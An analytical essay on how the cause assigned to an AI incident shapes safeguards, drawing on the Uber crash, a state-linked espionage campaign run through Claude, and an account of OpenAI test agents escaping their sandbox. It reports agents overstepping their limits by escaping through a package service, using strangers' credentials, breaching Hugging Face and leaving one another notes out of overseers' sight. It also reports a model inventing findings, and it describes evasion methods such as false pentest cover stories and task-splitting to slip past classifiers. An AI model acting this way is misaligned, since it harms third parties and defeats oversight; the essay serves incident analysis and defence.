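# Whether the cause assigned to an AI incident changes which safeguards follow

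## What does it mean to assign a cause to an AI incident?

An AI incident is an event in which the actions of an AI system cause harm or unauthorized access, or nearly do. AI developers investigate many incidents themselves, and outside researchers and public authorities investigate others. Investigators usually name a cause, or diagnosis: someone misused the model, the model acted in ways its developer never intended, or someone left open a system that should have been closed. People tend to choose fixes that match the diagnosis. A company that finds a malicious customer closes accounts, as Anthropic did after an espionage campaign used its model Claude in 2025, while a company that finds a fault in the model itself retrains it.

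Any incident has many causes, and a diagnosis picks out one or two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* uses the term "selection" for the question of how causes differ from background conditions. A house fire needs oxygen as much as it needs a spark, but nobody blames the oxygen. In *Cause and Norm*, Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) argue that people judge causes by imagining how things might have gone otherwise, and that their norms, meaning their sense of what is usual and what is right, determine which alternatives they consider. Air normally contains oxygen, so people don't imagine the house without it. If this is correct, a diagnosis includes a judgment about what ought to have been different as well as a claim about what happened, so two investigators could agree on everything in a log and still name different causes.

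### Four causes for one incident

Four types of cause cover most AI incidents. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. Misalignment means that the model acts against what its developer or user intended because of tendencies it learned in training. A mistake means that the model causes harm without recognizing that it is doing so. A security failure means that a boundary, permission or configuration lets a person or a model act where they should not.

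Suppose an employee of a wholesaler asks an AI agent (a model that can operate software on its own) to find out what a supplier charges its other customers. The agent finds a password that the supplier's technician left in a shared folder, logs in to the supplier's server and copies the confidential price list. This is misuse if the employee knew the prices were secret and worded the request to get them anyway. It is misalignment if the agent recognized that the password belonged to someone else and used it anyway because training had rewarded it for finishing tasks. It is a mistake if somebody had labeled the folder "our supplier login" and the agent relied on the label. In every case it is also a security failure, because the technician left a working password where any program could read it.

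The server's log would look the same in every version. Several of the diagnoses can also be true at once. The incident could involve a dishonest employee, a careless agent and an exposed password, and removing any one of them might have kept the prices private. Only misalignment and mistake conflict directly, because they imply different things about what the model knew.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) defines misalignment as the AI system "knowingly" causing harm against the developer's intent, but it uses "knowingly" very broadly. Harm counts as misaligned if it arises from an "intrinsic reason", a factor present in the model or its training that the model could in principle predict. The model need not be able to put the factor into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small detector that reads the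 model's internal activity, to pick it up. The paper's example of an extrinsic reason is a joke about death, told to a user who is at a funeral and has not mentioned it. The harm there depends on facts outside the model, so the joke is a mistake. By this standard, the agent with the mislabeled folder also made a mistake. But if training had taught it that it could use any password it found, the same login would be misalignment, even if the agent never deliberated about it.

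### From the cause to the safeguard

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), published on the law and security site Lawfare, argues that the two labels then in common use, misuse and accident, each carry an implicit policy counterfactual, an idea of what someone could have changed to avoid the harm. For misuse, that is the malicious person's motives, incentives or access, and for accident, the engineer's patience, competence or caution. The same reasoning can be applied to the four causes here, which gives a default mapping from each cause to safeguards, meaning measures intended to prevent, detect or limit harm from an AI system.

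| Diagnosis | What should have been different | Default safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The person's intent or access | Account bans, know-your-customer checks, classifiers |
| Misalignment | The model's learned dispositions | Changes to training |
| Mistake | The model's information or ability | Testing, more capable models, checks on actions before they take effect |
| Security failure | The boundary, permission or configuration | Access controls |

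An account ban blocks a known offender unless they find another way in. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks, a term from banking, establish who a user is and why they need access, which makes it harder for a banned user to return under a new name. A classifier is a separate model that scores how likely requests, outputs or actions are to be harmful and flags or blocks those above a threshold. Developers can also change training by altering the examples or scoring that shaped the behavior, so that the model is less likely to repeat it, whoever is asking. Access controls limit which systems, networks, credentials or models a person or program can reach. They work regardless of intent, for example by preventing an agent from reading a folder that contains a password.

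Shah and colleagues group pathways to harm by the measures that could address them. Their four categories are misuse, misalignment, mistakes and "structural risks", which are harms from the interplay of many parties that changing any one party would not have prevented. They count security among the remedies instead of making security failure a category. Security failure is an odd cause to assign to an incident because it already names the safeguard that was missing or broken.

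Even in Shah and colleagues' account, causes and safeguards do not match one to one. Their defenses against misuse include training a model to refuse harmful requests, and their defenses against misalignment include access control, since they advise treating the model as an untrusted insider. They also state that their areas overlap and that many real cases will be mixtures, for which they would start with measures from each area involved.

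That advice is sensible as long as the measures don't conflict, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) doubt that this always holds. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, which concerns catastrophe from future, generally intelligent systems, they argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A model that serves its user's wishes more faithfully will also serve a malicious user's. They think alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle. Where the measures do conflict, though, a wrong diagnosis could do more than waste effort, because the fix for one problem would make the other worse.

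*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) bases a different classification on actual cases. Mia Hoffmann, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), drew on more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of reported harms, to identify six mechanisms, then tested the classification on a random sample of 200 incidents. Harm by design, misuse and attacks on AI systems are intentional. AI failures, failures of human oversight and "integration harm", in which a system that works as intended does damage because of the setting it operates in, are unintentional. Misalignment is not a separate category. The case of the wholesaler's agent would presumably count as an AI failure whether or not the agent recognized the password as someone else's, so the classification would not distinguish a training problem from a plain error.

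Hoffmann defends sorting incidents by intent because whether the developer or the user meant harm determines whom an intervention has to target. Intent is often invisible from outside, and in borderline cases Hoffmann assumes that harm was unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. This rule is reasonable for a database, but it means that some diagnoses rest on a convention rather than on what an investigator found.

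### The last link in the chain

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that classifying harm from AI as either misuse or accident focuses attention on the last step before the harm, meaning the person who abused the technology or the system that misbehaved. They said the chain of causes is often much longer and offers many earlier places to intervene. Similarly, when studying an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set off the slide.

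Their example was a crash in March 2018, when a test car run by Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Commentators at first blamed the car's "incredibly brittle" vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, later investigations showed that the car had detected Herzberg early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned that feature off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

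Nine months after that essay, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, adopted its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The report supports the essay's main point, but it also shows that the commentators who blamed the car's perception were partly right. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, dropping the record of her movement each time, and so failed to predict her path. It registered a coming collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding her would have taken harder braking than Uber's design allowed. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do because of concerns about false alarms.

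The disabled factory brake also mattered. Volvo had built the car with its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber's setup disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path with the factory brake working and its sensors performing ideally. The car missed her in 17 of them and slowed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo and Uber told investigators that the brake was disabled because the two radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not rank competing commands. These technical reasons are more mundane than the motive given in the essay, but both could be true.

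The NTSB named the human operator in the driver's seat as the probable cause, rather than the vision system or the brake. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and would have had two to four seconds to react if she had been watching the road. The NTSB found that Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators also contributed, as did Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk. Yet most of the remedies were directed at organizations and equipment rather than at the operator. The NTSB addressed its six recommendations to the federal road safety regulator, the state of Arizona, an association of motor vehicle administrators and Uber. By then Uber had put a second operator back in its cars, installed cameras that raise an alert when the driver looks away, changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's brake could stay on, and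 rewritten the tracking software.

One crash cannot settle how diagnoses and safeguards relate in general, and the NTSB has unusual freedom to look past the last link in the causal chain. Interviews with 22 accident investigators in Sweden, published as *What you find is not always what you fix*, showed that many stop their analysis at "preventable causes", the level at which a practical remedy already exists. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, a review of eight investigation manuals, adds that the causes an investigation finds reflect the assumptions about accidents built into its manual. Neither study concerns AI, and 22 interviews is a small sample. But if AI incidents followed the same pattern, the available remedy would shape the diagnosis, which reverses the default mapping. An AI company that already runs classifiers and bans accounts every day, for example, would find it convenient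 to attribute an incident to misuse and look no further.

### Whose values, and which question

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, doubts that there is always a right answer about whether an incident is an accident, misuse or misalignment. In *Misalignment and misuse*, Grace (2020) imagines Bob, who can save his struggling business by adopting an AI system that devises strategy. Bob suspects that if everyone does the same, such systems will control everything within a few centuries, but he buys it anyway. The systems eventually pour all the resources in the universe into keeping 21st-century businesses nominally thriving. This looks like misalignment because it satisfies the machines' strange values, but it also looks like misuse because it required people like Bob to choose it knowingly. For the lawmakers who left the choice to Bob, it may have been an accident. Grace thinks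 the outcome needed both a misuser and a misaligned AI, so it makes little sense to trace it to one party's values.

An incident with a date and a server log is easier to analyze than Bob's story, which unfolds over centuries, but the same objection applies to any case where a person pushes for something and a model goes along. The question of whose intent produced the incident may have no single answer in such cases, but any of several changes would usually have stopped it, and an investigator can act on all of them.

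A diagnosis tends to combine two separate questions: what would prevent a recurrence, and who is answerable for what happened. US law separates them for the NTSB, which assigns no fault or blame and whose reports litigants may not use as evidence in civil suits for damages. Courts focus on the second question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the dominant legal use of causation is to assign responsibility to those who cause harm. The two questions can have different answers without contradiction. In March 2019, Arizona prosecutors said that Uber was not criminally liable for Herzberg's death (Insurance Journal, 2019). That November, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organization that had not made safety its top priority.

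The same distinction applies to the wholesaler's price list. The supplier can cancel the password immediately to prevent a repeat, without knowing what anyone intended. To decide whether to dismiss the employee, the wholesaler has to find out what the employee meant by the request. A court weighing the supplier's claim for compensation would also want to know who had a legal duty to prevent the login.

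## What follows when an incident is called misuse?

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage operation that used Claude Code, its tool for letting Claude write and run software. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labeled GTG-1002. The campaign is a good test of the default mapping because the human intent is plain. The operators picked their victims and lied to the model about who they were. If a misuse diagnosis ever leads to particular safeguards, it should do so in this case.

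### The GTG-1002 campaign

The operators targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. It believes this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out largely without human intervention.

Humans chose the targets and approved the main steps, including the move from surveying a network to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords, and the choice of which data to take. Claude did most of the work in between, mapping networks, finding weaknesses, testing passwords and sorting stolen files by their intelligence value. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. Anthropic estimated from the pace, volume and pattern of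 requests that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Requests peaked at several operations per second. The estimate measures labor and shouldn't be read as a share of responsibility.

Anthropic had trained Claude to avoid harmful behavior, so the operators falsely told it that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was helping with defensive testing. Such firms do break into systems with the owner's permission, which is called penetration testing. The operators' software also split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation, and gave them to separate copies of Claude that did not see the wider plan. The deception lasted long enough for the operators to launch the campaign, until the sustained activity triggered detection.

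Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. The operators had to check all its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outsiders can check little of this account, and they have only Anthropic's word for the 80 to 90 percent figure and the link to a state. The organizations and authorities that Anthropic notified may know more. Anthropic sees only what happens on Claude, and its report names no victims. The report also lists no technical indicators, such as the attackers' server addresses, that other defenders could have looked for in their own logs, though Anthropic's later reports do list some. MITRE, a US nonprofit that catalogs attack campaigns, follows Anthropic's description closely in its own entry but attributes the operation more cautiously,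 to an actor with a "likely" link to China.

### What Anthropic did about it

Over the ten days after detection, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organizations and coordinated with authorities. It then improved its classifiers for cyber misuse, started prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks early, and worked on new methods for investigating large, distributed operations.

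The report's response section mentions no change to Claude's training and no identity check. Anthropic may have made such changes without describing them there, so the omission is better evidence of what the company thought relevant to a misuse case than of everything it did. The investigators belonged to Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team, which investigates misuse and improves the company's defenses against it. Accident researchers would expect such a team to find misuse and to respond with tools it already operates. The diagnosis of misuse was surely correct, but it did not address other questions about the same events.

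Anthropic raises one objection in the report, asking why models should be released if people can misuse them on this scale. It answers that the same abilities are crucial for defense, and that its own investigators used Claude extensively to analyze the data from this campaign. This is a reason to keep offering the model to defenders, but it doesn't settle who else should get the same abilities, which identity checks are supposed to determine.

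### A ban removes an account

A ban stops any work in progress and has little downside for the provider if it has identified the right account. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, which it found through automated safeguards and human investigations. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reports in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) that 67.3 percent of the accounts, or about 560, had used AI for offensive tooling such as malware. Anthropic used what it learned from the banned accounts to update its classifiers and probes, so a ban can also help catch later attackers.

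However, a count of bans is a poor measure of success. It leaves out attackers Anthropic missed and cannot show how many banned users came back. A rising count could mean better detection or more crime.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, has better evidence on how people return after a ban. Its clearest example involves distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic prohibits this when a rival does it covertly and at scale. Anthropic says that operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba accessed Claude through two large pools of fraudulent accounts. The first held nearly 5,000 accounts with disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. When Anthropic banned that pool, the traffic quickly moved to the second. Because banning accounts individually achieves little, Anthropic now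 tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organization behind them and act against the whole group.

Some attackers use stolen API keys instead of opening an account. An API key is a string of characters that a program usually uses to connect to a model. It identifies the paying customer, so anyone who copies it can use the model at that customer's expense. In the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, media outlets and think tanks for a month, relying entirely on stolen keys. The activist rotated among the keys to blend in with their owners' traffic. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the activist had gained internal access to at least 14. Canceling a stolen key stops its use, but the account belongs to a victim, and the thief can switch to another key.

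### A classifier judges what it can see

Classifiers can catch an attacker nobody has identified yet because they analyze the content of the work. Lowering the blocking threshold catches more attacks but also interrupts more legitimate work.

GTG-1002 exploited a weakness of this design by splitting up its tasks. Suppose there is one attacker for every 10,000 honest testers among users doing security work, and attackers are twice as likely as honest testers to make a certain kind of request. After one such request, the odds that the user is an attacker are still only 2 to 10,000, far too low to justify a block. If the same user makes ten such requests, and each counts as independent evidence, the odds rise to 1,024 to 10,000, or about a one in eleven chance. After 20 requests, they exceed 100 to 1. A system can combine these weak signals into strong evidence only if it follows the user over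 time instead of scoring every request separately.

An attacker can split the requests among many accounts so that no single account accumulates enough evidence. The calculation also assumes that attackers and honest testers make different requests. If they make the same ones, as GTG-1002's cover story implied, reading more requests doesn't change the odds. The remaining evidence is the overall pattern of activity: how many unrelated organizations a user is probing, how fast, and what happens to the data afterwards. A real security firm might well test one client's network, but it would find it harder to explain 30 targets across several countries. This fits Anthropic's statement that the sustained nature of the attack eventually exposed it, and suggests that prototypes for early detection matter more than a better classifier for single requests.

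Attackers can also keep trying until a technique works. One Chinese AI lab sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract its hidden reasoning. Anthropic's defenses rejected the vast majority, but some succeeded, and the lab used those techniques in a larger campaign. Even if only one technique in a thousand worked, 12,000 attempts would yield about a dozen working techniques. A low failure rate per request will therefore not protect a provider for long, so the provider also needs to detect the pattern of repeated attempts.

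### Identity checks and tiered access

KYC checks address the GTG-1002 operators' claim to work for security firms, which bans and classifiers do not address. A provider could have tested that claim directly by asking for proof of employment.

OpenAI has built a program around this idea. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that Trusted Access for Cyber began in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people who do more to prove that they are defenders. Individual applicants go through a government ID check and a know-your-customer (KYC) check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Companies sign attestations and fill in an intake form that asks who they are and how they plan to use the access. Since September 1, 2026, individual members have also had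 to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device, which makes a stolen password much less useful. Those who refuse can still use ChatGPT, but only with standard access. The program is now called Daybreak Access, and OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* lists its tiers as Blue and Red.

Anthropic varies a model's safeguards according to who is using it. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the two models share the same base model, but Fable has conservative safeguards for general use, while Mythos drops them in areas such as cybersecurity for a small group of partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the company kept this arrangement for version 5.1, offering Mythos only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. This follows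 the logic of a misuse diagnosis, because it assumes that the risk depends more on the user than on the model.

There is some evidence that the stronger safeguards work. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos during the period of its September 2026 report, and every cyber case involved its Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. But Fable 5 came out in June, so it was available for only the last part of the period, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it detected. Zhipu, a Chinese AI lab, tried to distill cyber capabilities from Fable and gave up after the safeguards spoiled its results. Its employees then switched to another US company's leading model and to Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, expressly because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker.

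The most basic limit of identity checks is that identity is only a rough guide to intentions. One extortionist in Anthropic's report claimed to have collected legitimate rewards for reporting security flaws from two of the companies he was extorting. A member of a Chinese hacking group had interned at a real security company and was interviewing for a job at another. People like these might pass a check of their professional background without lying. An organization can also hide behind another one. Anthropic says that the Chinese AI company MiniMax used a shell company, not obviously linked to it, to run a service reselling access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. A state intelligence service could presumably set up a genuine cybersecurity firm if access required one.

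Criminals can also steal or counterfeit the proof of identity. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group that sent victims to imitation verification pages, let them complete another online service's real identity check, and then took over the verified session. The group did this to services outside the AI industry, but the method doesn't depend on what the service sells. The group also tried more than a dozen ways to access a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and all of them failed.

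The effectiveness of identity checks also depends on whom the provider checks and when. In April 2025 an analyst quoted in IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025) pointed out that OpenAI's ID check at the time verified an organization but not its individual users. A thief who copies a verified organization's key is therefore treated as verified. One way to address this is to repeat the check when behavior changes. By September 2026 Anthropic's systems could require identity verification from accounts that showed signs of abuse, such as reselling access or operating from countries where the company offers no service, and Anthropic bans accounts that fail. Identity checks therefore became one of its responses to misuse, although it presents them as a measure against distillation and does not link them to GTG-1002.

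### Attackers who go elsewhere

All these safeguards depend on the attacker using a service the provider controls. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI agents. It attributed the rise to attackers combining ready-made hacking frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

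Open-weight models and resold access defeat different safeguards. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy with no account to ban, no identity check, and no outside classifier screening the requests. Resold access still passes through the provider's systems, where its classifiers can screen the traffic, but the account belongs to the reseller or to the victim of a theft. Bans and identity checks therefore apply to someone other than the attacker.

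Open-weight models usually have some training to refuse harmful requests, but it is a weak barrier. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference in November 2026 that attackers find the safeguards of older open models easy to overcome and can start a new session and try again. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports that CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly delegate decisions to AI agents. In an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina, the attacker named the target and left the method to the agent, which found a way in within 90 minutes. GTG-1002 divided the work similarly a year earlier, and Anthropic says that every class of attacker it investigated now does so.

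The frameworks are widespread. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that Infrawatch, a security intelligence firm, has tracked 10,848 services running them on 8,105 machines. Some of these presumably belong to honest testers, for whom the frameworks were originally written.

How much a provider's safeguards can achieve depends on how far open models lag closed ones. An essay on Lawfare cites an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, which found it competitive with leading closed models on structured security tasks but weaker at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Those closed models had come out only a month or two earlier. By July 2026, researchers were telling the news site Axios that open-weight models were approaching the cyber capabilities of the leading US companies' models, and that underground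 markets were selling models with their safeguards already broken (Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026)). The security technologist Bruce Schneier expects that controls adopted only by the large companies will gain "a few months at best" (*Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*).

A delay of a few months could still protect defenders, but only those who use it to repair their systems. Zhipu's retreat from Fable also shows that at least one well-funded organization could not get what it wanted from the best-protected model. A provider that attributes an incident to misuse and responds with bans, classifiers and KYC can make its own service less useful to attackers, but it has much less influence on how many attacks take place.

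### The same campaign as misalignment

An investigator who started with the model would ask why the cover story worked on Claude. The lie seems to have taken little effort. In Anthropic's account, the operators claimed to work for security firms and gave Claude a role to play, and the report mentions no forged contract or other supporting evidence. A human penetration tester would normally want the owner's written permission before testing a system.

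Claude's acceptance of the false claim of authorization could be misalignment or a mistake. If Claude had no means of telling that the claim was false, it made a mistake in Shah and colleagues' sense. If training had left Claude with a tendency to accept any claim of authorization, the cause was in the model. The work was split among separate copies of Claude that saw only fragments, which suggests a mistake. Other details suggest a cause in the model. Claude kept track of campaigns over several days, and it sorted stolen files by intelligence value, which is an odd task for a defensive test. The report includes no transcripts or reasoning text, so a reader cannot tell whether Claude noticed that the task was odd and continued anyway.

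This reading would have added that question to the investigation and probably led to training Claude to ask for proof of permission or grow more suspicious when the work stops matching its stated purpose. It would also have called for testing whether the same story fooled the next model. Such training has an advantage over a ban or an identity check because the learned disposition applies to every user, including one with a stolen key.

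Even a model that treats requests with suspicion has limited means of verifying them. It cannot call a network's owner to check a request, and a user can reword a request until it sounds innocent. Anthropic reports that when Claude objected to political loyalty as a criterion for scoring staff at a Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic, the operator gave the criterion a neutral label and kept using it. Developers could not solve the problem by removing knowledge that can be misused, either. Schneier argues that, much as a doctor who can treat poisoning knows how to poison, a model that can find and repair vulnerabilities necessarily contains knowledge that an attacker can use.

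Claude's invented findings complicate the choice of diagnosis. An alignment team would treat them as a fault to correct, since a model should not claim to have a working password when it does not. But the fault helped GTG-1002's victims a little by slowing the attackers down, and a more truthful Claude would have served the attackers better. This is a modest real-world example of the conflict that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung described, in which a fix for misalignment increases the damage from misuse. The fault is still worth fixing because false reports also harm honest users, but a developer who makes the model more dependable has more reason to control who uses it.

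### The same campaign as a security failure

The attackers relied overwhelmingly on open source tools that security testers already use, and Anthropic concluded that the attackers' skill was in coordinating these tools. An investigator at one of the breached organizations would therefore ask why ordinary tools had worked.

The NCSC's findings from autumn 2026 suggest an answer, although they concern later attacks. The agency said none of the weaknesses it saw attackers exploit were new, and good security practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks. In its annual report, which covers the year from September 2025, it traced 88 percent of incidents at large organizations to four familiar routes, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts (ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*). The agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, blames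 years of neglected maintenance and says AI has exposed the resulting gaps.

Treating GTG-1002 as a security incident would have added repairs at the targets. The NCSC's eight-point advice, as summarized in Infosecurity Magazine, starts with knowing which systems are reachable from the internet and closing those that need not be. Several other points help against an attacker that sends many requests per second. Organizations can limit how many requests each account may make, keep detailed logs, and plant decoys that no legitimate user would touch. The attackers' speed makes them conspicuous, though Martin notes the agency's warning that future frameworks may be stealthier. These measures work the same way whether the attacker is using Claude, a stolen key or a downloaded model, so they cover the cases that escape a provider's safeguards.

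The most useful evidence for this reading would come from comparing the few organizations that GTG-1002 breached with the rest of the roughly 30 it targeted. Better defenses may have protected the others, or Anthropic may have banned the attackers before they got to those organizations. Anthropic's report does not explain the difference, and the company was poorly placed to investigate because it could see what Claude did but not how each victim had set up its network. Anthropic could notify the organizations, but only they could change their own systems.

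## What follows when an incident is called a security failure?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and, without being told to, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident is a good test of the security diagnosis because OpenAI had already treated an earlier stage as a security failure. In the first week of July, its staff found that the models had taken control of an internal service. The staff repaired the service and restarted the tests, and about a day later the models were on the internet again.

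### From the first alert to the breach

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find weaknesses in software and exploit them. OpenAI ran the models as agents in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, and did not intend the agents to have internet access. To let the agents install software, it connected the sandboxes to Artifactory, a commercial program that fetched software packages from outside and stored them on OpenAI's network. It also switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber work, to measure the most the models could do.

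Problems had begun in May, when agents in training runs started leaving notes for one another in Artifactory. By May 26, some had also used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both at about that time, but the leaders who handled the July response did not know about the notes.

On June 26, agents taking the ExploitGym evaluation gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, a scan for machines that accept connections. Responders traced the sweep to the evaluation and saw that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and get into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The alert may have seemed harmless because a test of hacking ability is bound to produce traffic that looks like hacking.

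The agents used Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working on July 4. On July 5 responders found an unauthorized account and altered settings, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. On July 5 and 6 they rebuilt it, removed a credential that many sandboxes had shared, blocked known vulnerable paths and restricted what agents could ask the service to do. OpenAI told JFrog, Artifactory's developer, about the flaw. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7.

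On July 8, agents reached the internet through a different flaw in the rebuilt service and set up a new message board there. Agents in several runs inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks. On July 10, one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the others. Between July 11 and 13, agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling one program to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines.

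Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, reported it to the police and announced it on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked the company whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own monitoring flagged the agents on July 19, eleven days after they escaped. On July 20 its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21.

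### What the July repairs left in place

Each repair made on July 5 and 6 addressed a flaw that responders had found, and the repairs seemed to work at first. On July 6, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. However, the service still accepted some requests from users who had not logged in, so removing the shared credential did not stop agents from using the service to communicate.

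The repairs also did not change the models. The agents that built the second message board ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the first board and the earlier route to the internet were available. Rebuilding Artifactory erased the notes, but not anything the model had learned from using them. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded this model for probing its surroundings.

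OpenAI fixed the flaw and then restarted the model that had exploited it, whereas a security team that fixes a flaw after a human intrusion hopes the intruder will not come back. OpenAI's response would have been reasonable if the flaw had been the whole problem. But the evaluation prompted capable models to look for flaws, on tasks that were often too hard for them, and they could still reach the same imperfect service.

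The number of agents made this worse. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), working for the research groups METR and Redwood Research, describe what they learned in six days on OpenAI's premises in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Greenblatt's summary (2026) states that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the unsanctioned channel between July 7 and 13. If each agent had a 1 in 500 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 91 percent, and that agent could then post the method for the rest. If repairs halved each agent's chance, the group's chance would still be about 70 percent. The real odds are unknown, and copies of one model probably try similar things, which would lower these figures. Still, patching a few flaws does less to stop many persistent agents than to stop a single intruder.

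*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes an unnamed OpenAI employee who said that models had broken out of sandboxes before and that the company always tried to patch the holes, but that nobody can patch "every single thing that a creative AI can do." On July 20, a day before it disclosed the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI revealed that it had shut down a different internal deployment after a model escaped its sandbox.

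The security diagnosis can't fairly be judged only by what OpenAI did on July 5 and 6, because a more drastic repair was available. After the July 19 alert, the company removed Artifactory from this research environment and at first blocked all outbound traffic from the environment. If it had done so two weeks earlier, the agents could not have used the route they found on July 8. The first responders correctly identified a security failure, but they treated it as a single flaw, when the problem was that untrusted agents could reach a complicated service with its own internet connection.

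### Would better isolation have been enough?

There is a good case that it would have protected Hugging Face. Flaws in Artifactory gave the agents their main route out. On July 9, an agent that had taken full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect to the internet directly, and OpenAI's network controls blocked it. It got out only by going through Artifactory. Two agents took over the machines around their sandboxes, so The Stack, a technology news site, was too generous when it inferred from OpenAI's early disclosures that the sandbox design was not the problem. But those takeovers alone did not get either agent online.

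Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Booth that a sandbox connected to a package service was never truly sealed. Khlaaf used to audit systems in nuclear plants, where operators often "air gap" machines by physically cutting them off from the internet. This would be harder for an AI company, because the model usually runs on different servers from the sandbox that carries out the agent's commands, and something has to connect the two. But OpenAI could have closed the opening that mattered in July by loading approved packages into each sandbox beforehand, though this would have been less convenient.

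Two events in May are harder to fit into this account. On May 13, an agent in a training run that OpenAI had given web access needed a missing file. It searched Hugging Face and tried to get the file with an access token that a stranger had accidentally exposed. On May 26, other agents with permitted web access found six exposed tokens, used them to create a repository on Hugging Face, and set up a relay there for their web requests. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting the May 26 activity, which came from an unrelated workload, to the July breach. But the agents involved showed the same willingness to use other people's credentials, and they did so without having to escape a boundary.

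Tighter rules on web access could have prevented much of this. A read-only connection would have stopped the agents from creating a repository, and a filter that removed credentials from outgoing requests would have made the tokens useless. But someone would have had to anticipate each trick. Some legitimate tasks also require an agent to log in or upload something, so the more an agent's work depends on outside systems, the less it can be isolated without preventing that work.

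The events inside OpenAI on July 19 support the security reading. Agents running on a different internal model, with different later training, found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used them to make themselves administrators again. Retraining the model behind the Hugging Face attack would not have stopped them, but a thorough cleanup of Artifactory might have.

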